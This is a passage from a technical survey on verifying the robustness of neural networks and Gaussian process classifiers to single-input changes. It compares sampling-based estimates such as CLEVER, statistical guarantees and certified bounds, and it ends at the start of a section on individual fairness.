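*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) traces this guarantee to a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks and points out that it requires no knowledge of how the function's values are distributed. The formula also doesn't include the number of inputs or the size of the network. Covering many inputs at once weakens the guarantee only a little. With a million samples for each of 784 pixels, the share that holds for all pixels together, at 95% confidence, is 9.7 in a million.

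The guarantee covers only inputs drawn the same way as the samples. If the base points are drawn uniformly from the box, it covers uniformly random inputs, few of which resemble a real loan applicant. If they come from a bank's past applicants, it covers future applicants only as long as they resemble the past ones. In either case, it doesn't cover someone who chooses the values to fool the model.

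The guarantee also doesn't limit how large the exceptions can be, because the proof uses only the order of the changes. If we multiplied every change larger than m by a thousand, the recorded sample, m and the guaranteed share would all stay the same. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) similarly note in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* that when the ranges of a network's units are estimated by sampling, a few inputs may violate those ranges by any amount.

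### A function on which sampling fails

Let the score be

f(x) = M · ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_12 − 11),

with twelve inputs between 0 and 1 and M any positive number. When all the inputs equal 1, the sum is 12 and the score is M. Lowering any one of them to 0 brings the sum down to 11 and the score down to 0. Every S_i is therefore equal to M.

The score is above 0 only where the sum exceeds 11, that is, where the shortfalls 1 − x_j add up to less than 1. These points form a corner of the cube with volume 1/12!, or 1 in 479,001,600. A change can move the score only if it starts or ends in this corner. Under uniform sampling, the start and the end each have a probability of 1/12! of lying there, so a random change moves the score with probability at most 2/12!. For a million random changes, the probability that any of them moves the score is at most 2,000,000/12!, or about 0.42%. The largest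 observed change in the score is therefore exactly 0 in more than 99.5% of such runs, whatever the value of M.

The statistical guarantee is correct here, since it allows up to 3 changes in a million to exceed 0 and about 4 in a billion do. A sampler would need about 780 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing any movement. Changes larger than M/2 are thousands of times rarer still, because they have to start or end in a smaller corner with 1/4,096 of the volume.

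Interval arithmetic finds the exact answer in one pass. The sum minus 11 lies between −11 and 1, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1 and the score between 0 and M. The bound on the change is therefore M, which is exact because each input enters the calculation only once. Neither method is better on every function, since in the earlier example with two units that partly cancel, interval arithmetic gave twice the true value and sampling came within about 1% of it.

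### How often sampling misses a region

The corner is one of the two linear regions of this function. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, measured how many such regions sampling misses in one-layer networks with random weights. Their method lists all the regions by adding one unit at a time. For each region found so far, it solves a small linear program to determine whether the new unit switches on or off somewhere inside, and splits the region in two if it does. They gave uniform random sampling the same computing time and counted the regions it hit, averaging over five runs.

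| Inputs | Units | Regions | Regions hit by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | 256 | 631 | 611 |
| 4 | 64 | 1,107 | 866 |
| 4 | 256 | 95,954 | 70,635 |
| 8 | 64 | 8,396 | 2,875 |
| 8 | 128 | 386,566 | 136,748 |

Sampling found almost every region when the network had two inputs, but only about a third when it had eight. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that uniform sampling finds regions of large volume very efficiently, but that the computation needed to find the small ones grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

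A trained network may have a different mix of large and small regions, and a region that sampling misses isn't necessarily steep. But a region with little volume can be long: the corner in the twelve-input example fills about two billionths of the cube, yet its edges are as long as the cube's. Changing a single input can cross the full length of such a region, so missing a steep one can mean missing a large change in the output.

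### Searching instead of sampling

A search uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next ones. It usually follows the gradient, the list of the score's slopes with respect to each input. A standard procedure called backpropagation computes the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. To look for a large effect of input i, the search starts from a random base point with an old and a new value for that input, and computes the gradient of the difference between the two scores. It then moves all d + 1 numbers a small step in the direction that increases the difference, puts any that have left the box back inside it, and repeats the process.

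A poor search wastes time but can't produce an invalid lower bound. It can stop at a point where no small step helps, even though a much larger change exists elsewhere, so people run it from many starting points. In the twelve-input example, even this is unlikely to help, because the gradient is 0 at almost every starting point and the search never moves from there.

One-pixel attacks search for a single pixel in an image whose change makes the classifier choose another class. A greyscale image with 784 pixels and 256 grey levels allows only 199,920 such changes, so a program can try them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels allows about 17 billion, so an attacker can instead use an evolutionary search, which maintains a set of candidate positions and colours, recombines them, and keeps those that lower the correct class's score the most. The search needs no gradients, unlike attacks such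 as sigma-zero, which use them to find a few pixels to change.

The result depends a lot on the choice of search. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compares two gradient-based attacks on the same networks. Both may change every pixel of an image, and the better attack is the one that alters the image's class with a smaller change. The attack by Carlini and Wagner minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to alter the class. On one classifier of handwritten digits, it found changes with an average Euclidean size of 1.50. The iterative fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount at each step, found changes averaging 4.44. But when size was measured as the largest change to any one pixel, the iterative method did better, with 0.288 against 0.455 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Running only one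 of the attacks would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness by one of the two measures.

### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that didn't depend on an attack. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), is based on a theorem about the margin g by which the predicted class beats some other class on an image. If the slope of this margin is at most L everywhere in a ball of possible changes around the image, then no change within the ball of size less than g/L lets the other class overtake. The value g/L would be a certificate if L were a proven limit, such as a certified slope bound, but CLEVER estimates L from samples.

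The program draws 1,024 random points in the ball, computes the length of the gradient at each, and keeps the largest. It does this 500 times and fits a probability distribution to the 500 maxima. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large samples, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions. Gradient lengths in the ball have a finite maximum, so Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end. They take the fitted upper end as L. It can exceed every gradient length in the sample, which partly compensates for steeper points the sample missed.

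CLEVER worked on classifiers of full-size photographs, with 150,528 inputs, when verifiers worked only on very small networks. On most photographs the score was below the smallest change that an attack had found, as a lower bound should be. But on up to 25% of the images for Inception-v3, one of the three large networks, the score was larger than a change that altered the class. Weng and colleagues describe this excess as fairly small. It was larger on a network with one hidden layer for small colour images. When the target was the runner-up class, that network's average score was 0.599, although Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of only 0.262.

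A standard statistical test gave little reason to doubt the fitted distributions. However, the test checks only the 500 observed maxima, so it can't rule out a rare, steeper region that none of the samples hit.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to construct such a case. He put a staircase function in front of a network, rounding each input up to one of 255 levels. This barely affects the network's answers, since it only reduces the inputs to ordinary 8-bit precision. But the score becomes flat everywhere except at the jumps, so every sampled gradient is 0 and CLEVER gives the same result as it would for a constant network. CLEVER's theorem doesn't apply to functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced them with steep ramps. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost never land on one.

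This is an example of gradient masking, which means defending a model by making its gradients useless to an attacker. Goodfellow adds that rounding errors in a computer can have the same effect by accident, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. He writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The twelve-input function also has a masked gradient, even though it has no staircase. If CLEVER drew its 512,000 points from the whole cube, the chance that every gradient was 0 would be at least 99.89%.

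Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they intended the score for a network's designers, who know about any staircase and can work around it. Their program still sends the image through the staircase, but ignores the staircase when it computes the gradient. They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 photographs, using a random class as the target. The average score was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 when they cut each colour from 8 bits to 3, and 0.278 when they applied JPEG compression, so neither step made the network look more robust.

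The reply deals with masking that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already accepted that reasonable estimates might be possible in that case. Weng and colleagues also argue that sampling many points and using the network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities avoids other common kinds of masking. That makes an unnoticed failure less likely but still possible. The scores that were too high for Inception-v3 came from an ordinary network with no masking layer.

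The CLEVER score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the smallest change that alters the class. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), by most of the same researchers, describes it as an estimate without certificates. The paper presents methods that do provide certificates, which at the time could handle networks with up to seven layers and somewhat more than 10,000 units.

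### Guarantees between sampling and proof

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 give different statistical guarantees. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues apply Wilks's result to one box of inputs at a time. Their program, RF-ProVe, looks for boxes in which a network has a chosen property, such as giving a particular command. A collection of small decision trees, trained on 20,000 sampled inputs, proposes the boxes. The program requires about 1,380 sampled points in each box and accepts the box only if all of them have the property. This gives 99.9% confidence, for each box, that at least 99.5% of its volume has the property. Because the confidence applies to each box separately, a run that tests a thousand candidates may well accept one that falls below 99.5%.

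RF-ProVe is much faster than proof. On a simulated aircraft controller, it covered 90% of the relevant inputs with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. PREMAP, a tool that proves its boxes correct, covered 79% with 1,002 boxes in 656 seconds. But RF-ProVe guarantees nothing about the remaining 0.5% of each box. If we used it to find where changing x_1 leaves the score of the twelve-input function unchanged, its test would almost certainly accept the whole cube.

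PT-LiRPA, a method by Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, uses sampling inside a linear relaxation. A relaxation needs a range for each unit, and the proven ranges tend to become too wide in the deeper layers. PT-LiRPA replaces them with the smallest and largest values that each unit reached on a random sample. The basic version guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the bounds hold for all but a chosen share of the inputs. On the twelve-input function, the sum would almost certainly stay below 11 in a million samples, so PT-LiRPA would treat the unit as always off and give an upper bound of 0.

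Marzari and colleagues then try to extend the guarantee to every input. If the slope is at most L, a sample within distance Δ/L of the input that gives the true minimum has a value within Δ of that minimum. But the chance of a sample landing that close shrinks exponentially with the number of input variables. For twelve variables between 0 and 1, a million samples and Δ equal to a tenth of L, their formula guarantees only about a one-in-a-million chance that at least one sample is close enough.

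Their practical version therefore relies on extreme value theory, like CLEVER. It widens each sampled range by an amount that depends on the gap between the two most extreme values and on the spread of the values behind them. The widened ranges then hold for all inputs with at least 99% confidence, provided that the extremes of the sample already follow the distribution that the theory predicts for very large samples. In the paper's demonstration on a network with two inputs, the widened range for the output still ended at 18.83, below the true maximum of 18.89. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the widened ranges only for the units inside the network. The relaxation then gives an upper bound of 24.3, the same as with proven ranges, and a lower bound of −34.9, compared with −42 from proven ranges and a true minimum of −33. On trained image classifiers, with ten images for each,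 the method's estimates of how large a change the network could withstand were up to 3.6 times what an early relaxation called CROWN could prove.

Other guarantees concern averages. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes gRoMA, a tool for use in AI regulation. The tool draws random inputs from one output category, computes a robustness score for each, and averages the scores. The guarantee is that this average lies within a preset margin of the true average for the category.

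In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add random noise to the inputs and measure a network's mean squared error over a whole data set. By repeating this, they estimate a level that the error stays below in 95% of trials. For a heart disease classifier, noise of one standard deviation in every numeric input raised this level to 1.9 times the error without noise. For a breast cancer classifier, 0.3 standard deviations were enough to double it. This method is useful for judging the effect of everyday measurement errors, but a large change in one patient's score may hardly affect the average. The noise can also change many inputs at once, except in two small data sets with a single input.

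Some methods can also prove limits on a probability without relying on statistical confidence. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples only to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs. It then uses regression trees to divide the input space along this boundary and identifies safe and unsafe regions. The probabilities of these regions give a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. For the twelve-input function, such a method could prove at most that the score exceeds 0 with a probability of 1 in 479,001,600, which is true for every value of M.

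## A Gaussian process classifier divided into cubes

A Gaussian process classifier has no layers, and its score is a single weighted sum. This makes it possible to bound the effect of changing one input from every base point at once. Smith and colleagues described an algorithm for this in a 2019 preprint and, in several experiments, also searched for the largest actual change. The 2023 journal version adds fuller proofs and some new experiments.

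### A score made of bumps

Let p_1, …, p_N be the training points, the examples with known classes from which the classifier learns. The score of an input x is

f(x) = α_1 k(p_1, x) + … + α_N k(p_N, x), where k(p, x) = v · exp(−|x − p|²/(2l²)).

The kernel k is a bell-shaped bump of height v centred on the training point p. At a distance of one lengthscale, l, from the centre, the bump has fallen to 61% of its height. The weights α_j can be positive or negative, so the bumps raise the score in some places and lower it in others. The score is almost linear over the box of allowed inputs if the lengthscale is large compared with the box, but it can rise and fall many times if the lengthscale is small.

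A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and the kernel sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. If we know the function's values at the training points, the average of all the functions that fit them is a weighted sum of kernels, and we find the weights by solving N linear equations. In classification we know only the classes of the training points, so Smith and colleagues first compute the most probable scores at those points (the Laplace approximation) and treat them as the known values. The algorithm handles only two classes, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns a score f into the probability of one of them.

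### Following one input through the cubes

The kernel is the product of a factor that depends only on input i and a factor that depends only on the other inputs. For training point j, call these factors b_j and r_j. If input i moves from s to t, r_j stays the same, and the score changes by

α_1 r_1 (b_1(t) − b_1(s)) + … + α_N r_N (b_N(t) − b_N(s)).

Since every r_j is positive, replacing each α_j(b_j(t) − b_j(s)) with its largest possible value gives a valid upper bound. The bound is loose because s and t are chosen separately for each training point, while in a real change all training points share one s and one t. Smith and colleagues give the example of four bumps of height 1 in a row, with little overlap. Moving along the row from a gap to a peak can raise the score by about 1, but the bound is 4 because it adds a separate rise for each bump.

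Cutting the box into cubes limits this disagreement. A change to input i travels in a straight line through a row of cubes, and the program treats every combination of first and last cube separately. Take a move towards larger values of input i. In each cube, the program bounds the rise in α_j b_j according to what the path does there:

- If the path starts inside the cube and leaves it, the bound is the largest rise from any point of the cube to its far face.
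- If the path enters the cube and ends inside, the bound is the largest rise from the near face to any point of the cube.
- If the path crosses the whole cube, the change from one face to the other is an exact number, which may be negative.
- If the path stays inside the cube, the bound is the largest rise between two points of the cube in the direction of travel.

A bump has one peak, so the program evaluates it only at the two faces and, if the peak lies between them, at the peak. Adding the results along the path gives a number β_j for each training point.

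For example, suppose a training point has weight 1, its bump along input i has its centre at 0.3 and a lengthscale of 0.2, and the range from 0 to 1 is cut into quarters. The bump's height is 0.325 at 0, 0.969 at 0.25, 0.607 at 0.5 and 0.080 at 0.75. For a path that starts in the first quarter and ends in the third, the largest rise in the first quarter is 0.969 − 0.325 = 0.644. Crossing the second quarter changes the height by 0.607 − 0.969 = −0.362, and the third quarter adds 0 because the bump only falls there. The total is 0.282, which is exactly the largest rise such a path can have, from 0 to 0.5.

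For a single training point the sum is always exact, because the heights at the faces between cubes cancel. The bound is loose only when the sum uses different places within the first or last cube for different training points. Thinner cubes limit how far apart these places can be. In the example with four bumps, cutting the row into three slices brings the bound for a path from the first slice to the last below 1.5. But a row of s cubes has s(s + 1)/2 combinations of first and last cube, so the computation grows with the square of s.

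To cover decreases in f, the program reverses the sign of every weight and runs again. This is valid because a decrease in f is an increase in −f.

### Bounding the remaining sum

For each path, the change is at most β_1 r_1 + … + β_N r_N. This sum of bumps depends on the other d − 1 inputs, so the program has to bound its maximum over all their allowed values.

If all the β_j are positive and there are few inputs, a grid is enough to bound the sum. The program evaluates the sum at grid points a distance g apart and multiplies the largest value by exp(g²m/(8l²)), where m is the number of dimensions and l is the lengthscale. No point is further than g√m/2 from the nearest grid point, and a single bump falls from its peak by this factor over that distance. Smith and colleagues prove that a sum of bumps can't fall from its peak by a larger factor over the same distance. With a lengthscale of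 1, a spacing of 0.1 and three dimensions, the factor is only 1.004.

The proof assumes that the slope is zero at the highest point, which may be false if that point is on the region's boundary. The result still holds if the grid includes the region's faces, as the journal version's wording requires, because the slope along the face is zero there and a grid point on the same face is close enough. A grid that does not include the faces could give an invalid bound. For example, with a bump centred at 3, a region from 0 to 1 and grid points at 0.25 and 0.75, the true maximum is 1.7 times the largest grid value, but the factor allows for a ratio of only 1.03.

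Grids become impractical as inputs are added. At a spacing of 0.1, the 13 other inputs of a credit data set would need about 35 trillion grid points. The program therefore projects the centres of the bumps onto the few directions in which they vary most. Projection never increases the distance between two points, and a bump is higher at shorter distances. With positive weights, the projected sum is therefore at least as high as the original, which makes the step sound. However, projection can bring together bumps that are far apart in the original space. If there are only four bumps, their centres fit into three dimensions, so projecting onto those three leaves the distances between them unchanged.

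Both steps fail with negative weights, which arise when a training point's contribution falls as the path crosses a cube. Dropping the negative bumps would still give a valid bound, since it only raises the sum. To get a tighter bound, the program merges each negative bump with the nearest positive one. It replaces the pair with a single positive bump whose peak has the same height and location as the pair's highest point.

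Smith and colleagues prove that the new bump is nowhere below the pair. Their proof has a small error, a turning point that doesn't exist, but the result is correct and has a shorter proof. Choose units so that the bumps are e^(−x²) and a negative multiple of e^(−(x−a)²), with a > 0. The highest point of the pair then lies on the other side of 0, at some −c. Writing u for x + c and dividing by e^(−x²), the claim becomes

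1 ≤ (c/(a + c)) · e^(2au) + (a/(a + c)) · e^(−2cu).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two exponentials, and their exponents average to 0 under the same weights. Because the exponential function is convex, the right-hand side is at least e^0 = 1. Extra dimensions multiply both sides by the same positive factor, so the claim still holds.

To save time, the program first runs with few slices, then reruns only the paths with the largest bounds, using more slices. Smith and colleagues call this enhancement, and it amounts to one round of branch and bound. It is valid if the final bound is at least as large as the first-pass bound of every path that the program did not rerun. They do not state this condition in their description.

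### Digits with nine pixels

Smith and colleagues ask how many inputs an attacker would have to change to cause a "confident misclassification", in which the classifier goes from confidently putting a point in one class to confidently putting it in the other. They call a score confident if it is below the 5th percentile of the training points' scores or above the 95th. The distance between these percentiles is the threshold that the change in score has to reach.

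Their most detailed comparison used a classifier trained on 100 handwritten digits, shrunk to 3 by 3 pixels, to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. It was right 72% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The threshold was 0.532. Halving the range of every pixel gave 2^9 = 512 cubes. For any one pixel, these form 256 rows of two cubes, and each row has three paths, so covering all nine pixels in both directions takes 13,824 bounds.

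The largest of these bounds was 0.988. Smith and colleagues also tried a million random one-pixel changes, which moved the score by at most 0.246. The threshold of 0.532 lay between these numbers, so they didn't settle whether changing one pixel could cause a confident misclassification. Smith and colleagues then reran the algorithm with a finer grid of 24 steps, and the certified bound fell to 0.509. This is below the threshold, so changing one pixel can't cause a confident misclassification from any of the possible images. For zeros against ones, a quicker run proved that at least three pixels have to change.

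The certified bound was still twice the largest change found. Some of this gap may exist because the random search missed larger changes. A one-pixel change involves ten numbers, the nine original pixels and the new value. If the largest change requires each number to be in the tenth of its range nearest a particular end, a random trial has a one in ten billion chance of meeting that condition. Following the gradient might have found larger changes, but Smith and colleagues report only random trials here.

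They found smaller gaps on two artificial data sets. On the first, which has two clusters of points in three dimensions, they let two inputs change at once. They cut the box into a 4-by-4-by-4 grid and then refined the 100 paths with the largest bounds. The second has 50 training points in eight dimensions, grouped in three clusters along the diagonal of the box. No linear classifier can separate its classes, but the Gaussian process classifier was 96% accurate.

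| Data | Inputs changed | Certified upper bound | Largest change found | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 2 of 3 | 3.94 | 3.49 | 3.97 |
| Three clusters | 1 of 8 | 0.220 | 0.144 | 0.321 |
| 3-by-3 digits, 512 cubes | 1 of 9 | 0.988 | 0.246 | 0.532 |
| 3-by-3 digits, refined | 1 of 9 | 0.509 | 0.246 | 0.532 |

On the two clusters, the certified bound is only 13% above the largest output change found with a million random input changes, and it is just small enough to prove that all three inputs have to change.

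### Credit data: more slices, more bumps

A data set of Australian credit applications has 14 inputs, some numerical and some categorical. Smith and colleagues trained a classifier on 400 of the applications, and it reached 80% accuracy. They sliced the box only along the changing input. The threshold was 2.132.

| Slices | Bound for one input | Bound for two inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 4.96 | 49 s |
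| 4 | 2.23 | 4.32 | 44 s |
| 6 | 2.08 | 4.09 | 53 s |
| 10 | 1.97 | 3.92 | 53 s |
| 30 | 1.90 | 3.74 | 73 s |
| 100 | 1.88 | 3.68 | 335 s |

Six slices were enough to prove that changing one input can't cause a confident misclassification. The bound then levelled off, and going from 30 slices to 100 lowered it by only 0.02. With that many slices, the start and end of each path are almost fixed, so any remaining looseness must come mainly from bounding the sum over the other inputs. More slices would not prove that three inputs are needed, because the bound for two is far above the threshold.

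This classifier was trained on 400 applications but has only four bumps, because Smith and colleagues replaced the training points with four inducing points. These are artificial points whose positions the program chooses so that the classifier still fits the original data well. Using inducing points is a standard way to make Gaussian processes faster, and here it also tightens the bound. The certificate holds only for the simplified classifier, so a bank that wanted the guarantee would have to use that one.

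With more inducing points, the certified bound grew enormously:

| Inducing points | Accuracy | Threshold | Bound for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2.28 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.13 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 82% | 1.44 | 23.22 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.33 | 70.77 |

Smith and colleagues offer two explanations. Adding more bumps loosens the bound directly, and bumps that are closer together can make the score itself steeper. A steeper score can hardly explain a bound of 70.77 when 90% of the training scores lie within a range of 1.33. It seems more likely that the algorithm doesn't properly account for cancellation between bumps. When training points are close together compared with the lengthscale, the equations for their weights are nearly identical, and the solution often has large weights of opposite sign whose bumps almost cancel.

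Merging bumps in pairs can't capture cancellation among three bumps. For example, three bumps of the form e^(−x²), centred at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 with weights 1, −2 and 1, have a sum that is never above 0.009. The program would merge the negative bump with one of its neighbours, giving a pair whose maximum is close to zero, but the other neighbour would still add its full height of 1. The bound would therefore be over a hundred times too high.

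For the journal version, Smith and colleagues tested 5 million pairs of points that differ in one, two or three inputs. With six or more inducing points, they found single-input changes that reached the threshold, and with four, they found two-input changes that did. Because these numbers match the certified minimums, Smith and colleagues conclude that the classifier is vulnerable and that the bounds are not excessively loose. This is correct for the number of inputs, but the match is weak evidence about the size of the bound. With ten inducing points, a change of 1.33 is enough to reach the threshold, so a bound of 70.77 could be fifty times too high without affecting the count. With two inducing points, the numbers did not match, since the certified minimum was two inputs but no sampled two-input change reached the threshold.

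Adding inducing points can also strengthen the result. Smith and colleagues tried between 4 and 128 inducing points on 8-by-8 images of digits, again separating 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Only the classifier with 128 let them prove that two pixels are needed. They found this surprising and suspect it has to do with where the inducing points lie.

### Larger problems

On the other data sets, Smith and colleagues compared the Gaussian process classifier with logistic regression, whose score is linear, so its S_i are known exactly. With 100 training points from the credit data and no inducing points, they proved that at some lengthscales at least three inputs have to change for the Gaussian process classifier, while one was enough for logistic regression. On data about forged banknotes, which has four inputs, the Gaussian process classifier needed at least two changes and logistic regression needed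 one. The Gaussian process classifier did best on the banknote data at the shortest lengthscale, where it was more accurate and more robust than at medium ones. On most data sets, however, longer lengthscales gave stronger guarantees.

On the spam data, which have 57 inputs, both classifiers were over 85% accurate, but the method could not certify a bound below the threshold for any input of either classifier. For logistic regression, this means a single input really can cause a confident misclassification. For the Gaussian process classifier, it might also mean that the bound is too loose. Smith and colleagues suspect that some data make protection difficult for any classifier.

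The largest test was to distinguish zeros from ones in full-size digit images of 28 by 28 pixels. Of the 784 pixels, 475 varied enough to be useful. With 1,000 training images, four inducing points and a lengthscale of 10, the classifier labelled all test images correctly, and the algorithm proved that at least 76 pixels have to change. With a lengthscale of 2.15, accuracy was 90.5% and the guarantee was 15 pixels. These guarantees are strong, but the task is easy and the classifiers use only four inducing points.

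Smith and colleagues set the lengthscale and kernel height of another classifier of zeros and ones to the values that best fit the data. The algorithm certified that at least three pixels have to change. They then attacked the classifier, starting from 470 confidently classified test images. The attack repeatedly picked the pixel with the steepest slope and searched all its values for the one that moved the score the most. A simpler attack that sets each pixel to an extreme value often failed, because far from the training data all the bumps are low and the score returns to about 0. The best attack needed five pixels, so the true minimum is three, four or five.

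### A threshold taken from the training data

Smith and colleagues chose percentiles because fixed probabilities can make a poor classifier look safe. Regularisation, a common part of training, shrinks the weights of a logistic regression. With enough shrinkage, no input in the box can reach a probability of 95%, so the classifier seems perfectly robust when it has only become less confident. Percentiles of the training scores shrink along with the weights, so the comparison is fairer.

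But a score can be "confident" in this sense while its probability is far from certain. In the example with two clusters, the percentiles were −2.03 and 1.94, which correspond to probabilities of 12% and 87%. On the credit data, the percentiles were 2.132 apart, which corresponds to about 26% and 74% if they lie symmetrically around 0. The same assumption gives 46% and 54% for the three clusters. Smith and colleagues motivate their definition with a car that goes from 99% sure a light is red to 99% sure it is green, which would take a change of 9.2 in the score.

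Meeting the threshold also does not rule out ordinary changes of decision. Suppose that an applicant in the credit example has a score of 1.07, at the 95th percentile, and that the decision changes at 0. The certified bound of 1.88 guarantees only that changing one input cannot lower this score below −0.81, which rules out a confident refusal but not an ordinary one. Ruling out any refusal of this applicant would require S_i to be below 1.07. Anyone who prefers this stricter threshold can apply it to the same bounds.

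The preprint wrongly gives the distance between the scores for probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 as 2.94, which is only the distance from 0 to the score for 0.95. The full distance is twice that, 5.89. A change of 2.94 centred on 0 only takes the probability from 19% to 81%. The preprint uses 2.94 for a logistic regression on 8-by-8 digits whose two largest weights are 1.26 and 1.14, and concludes that at least three pixels have to change. With the correct distance, at least six do, because five pixels could move the score by at most 1.26 + 4 × 1.14 = 5.82.

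The journal version drops this calculation but repeats the 2.94 in a figure caption. The error doesn't affect the other experiments, which all use percentiles. The numbers for the three clusters, the two credit tables and the attack that needed five pixels are the same in both versions. The 3-by-3 digits and the two clusters appear only in the preprint.

### The uncertainty that the bound leaves out

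For each input, a Gaussian process gives an average score and a range of plausible scores, which is wide far from the training data. The algorithm bounds only the average. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) criticise this in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, because a full prediction averages the probability over all plausible scores.

This averaging always moves a probability towards one half, but it can still increase the difference in probability between two inputs, because the uncertainty can differ between them. If the average score is 3 at both and the variance is 0 at one and 100 at the other, the probabilities are about 95% and 62%. In the journal version, Smith and colleagues answer that averaging can only make changes in the probability smaller, which isn't true in general. A weaker claim holds and is enough for many purposes. Because of the shift towards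 one half, a prediction can reach 95% only if the average score is at least 2.94, so going from 5% to 95% still requires the average score to change by at least 5.89. The predicted class depends only on the sign of the average score, so bounds on ordinary changes of decision are unaffected too.

Patanè and colleagues bound the full prediction with a branch-and-bound method. It encloses the lowest and highest class probabilities over a region around one test point, and gets as close to the true values as the user wants in a finite number of steps. Smith and colleagues' algorithm has no comparable guarantee that its bound converges to the true maximum. The branch-and-bound method also handles more than two classes. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues published the first version in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019) and tested it on spam and digits.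 Because Patanè and colleagues' results are local, they don't replace a bound that covers every applicant or image in advance.

Smith and colleagues compare their bound with an earlier one, which is also local. *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Peck, Roels and colleagues, 2017) derives a minimum size for any change that alters a neural network's answer. The calculation is fast, taking time at most proportional to the number of parameters, but it applies to one given sample at a time. The preprint presents it as a bound that can start from any location, and the journal version adds that one still has to choose the starting point.

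The bounds were also very loose. In NIPS's published reviews of the work (2017), one reviewer objected that the smallest successful attacks were several orders of magnitude larger than the bounds, but added that a better attack might narrow the gap.

*Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) bounds the probability that a function's value somewhere in a neighbourhood of a test point differs from its value at that point by more than a given amount. The function is drawn at random from the trained Gaussian process. Checking single points would be misleading, because if each of ten independent points is safe with probability 0.85, all ten are safe with a probability of only about 0.2. The paper therefore uses inequalities for the maximum of a Gaussian process over a whole region. *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial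 Examples* (2024) gives an upper bound on the probability that an attack on a Gaussian process classifier succeeds. Neither paper gives a limit on S_i.

### From bumps to neural networks

Parts of the algorithm don't depend on the kernel. For any score, one can cut the box into cubes, follow a single-input change through a row of them, and rerun the worst paths with finer cuts. The worked example with two ReLU units used the same idea by comparing every pair of start and end cells in a slice. Adding the bounds for several inputs and comparing the total with a threshold also works for any classifier.

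The split into a factor for input i and a factor for the other inputs is specific to this kernel. A network with one hidden layer is also a weighted sum, of units instead of bumps, but a unit such as ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) doesn't split this way. A verifier therefore has to bound the effect of x_1 and the value of x_2 together.

The steps for the remaining sum rely on the kernel even more. The grid step requires a limit on how fast the score can rise between grid points. A bump's shape provides this limit directly, but a network's verifier has to prove one first. The projection works because a bump only gets higher as distances shrink. A network has no such property, so removing directions could either raise or lower its score. Merging two bumps into one also has no direct counterpart in a network.

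Changing the kernel can make the bound too loose to be useful. Smith and colleagues extended the method to the exponential kernel, which has a sharp point at its centre, by enclosing it between weighted sums of seven bell-shaped kernels of different widths. They compared the two kernels on images of digits shrunk to 35 pixels. The bell-shaped kernel had a threshold of 2.439 and a bound of 1.88, so changing one pixel can't reach the threshold. The exponential kernel had a threshold of 3.182 and a bound of 5.744, which is too high to rule this out, even though the accuracy was about the same, at 76.5% against 74%. Smith and colleagues attribute the higher bound partly to the approximation, but mainly to the steeper score that the exponential kernel produces.

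Any other classifier whose score is a weighted sum of these bumps could use the algorithm unchanged. Smith and colleagues suggest applying it layer by layer to deep Gaussian processes, in which each process's output is the next one's input. They also mention that very wide neural networks behave like Gaussian processes, so the method might one day bound some networks. A network of ordinary width only approximates this behaviour, so a certificate for it would also need a proven limit on how much the network differs from the Gaussian process.

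## Networks that make decisions about people: changing one protected attribute

Smith and colleagues treated all 14 inputs of their credit data alike, but some inputs matter more than others. Many people would object if a bank refused a man a loan that it would have given to a woman with identical finances. A classifier is individually fair, in the strict sense, if changing only a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, never changes the decision. For any two points x and x′ in the box D that differ only in the protected coordinate, f(x) and f(x′) must lie on the same side of the threshold.

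This is a global single-input property. It holds if S_i is 0 for the protected input, but it can also hold with a positive S_i, as long as changing that input never moves the output across the threshold. For one known person and an attribute with two values, running the network twice shows whether the decision changes, but a proof has to cover everyone who might apply.

Changing only one attribute can also produce a record of an impossible person. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) gives the example of a man recorded as a "husband", whose relationship must change to "wife" if his sex changes. A guarantee about sex alone does not cover both changes, but the sum of the S_i for sex and relationship still limits their combined effect on the score.

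### Why a robustness verifier does not fit

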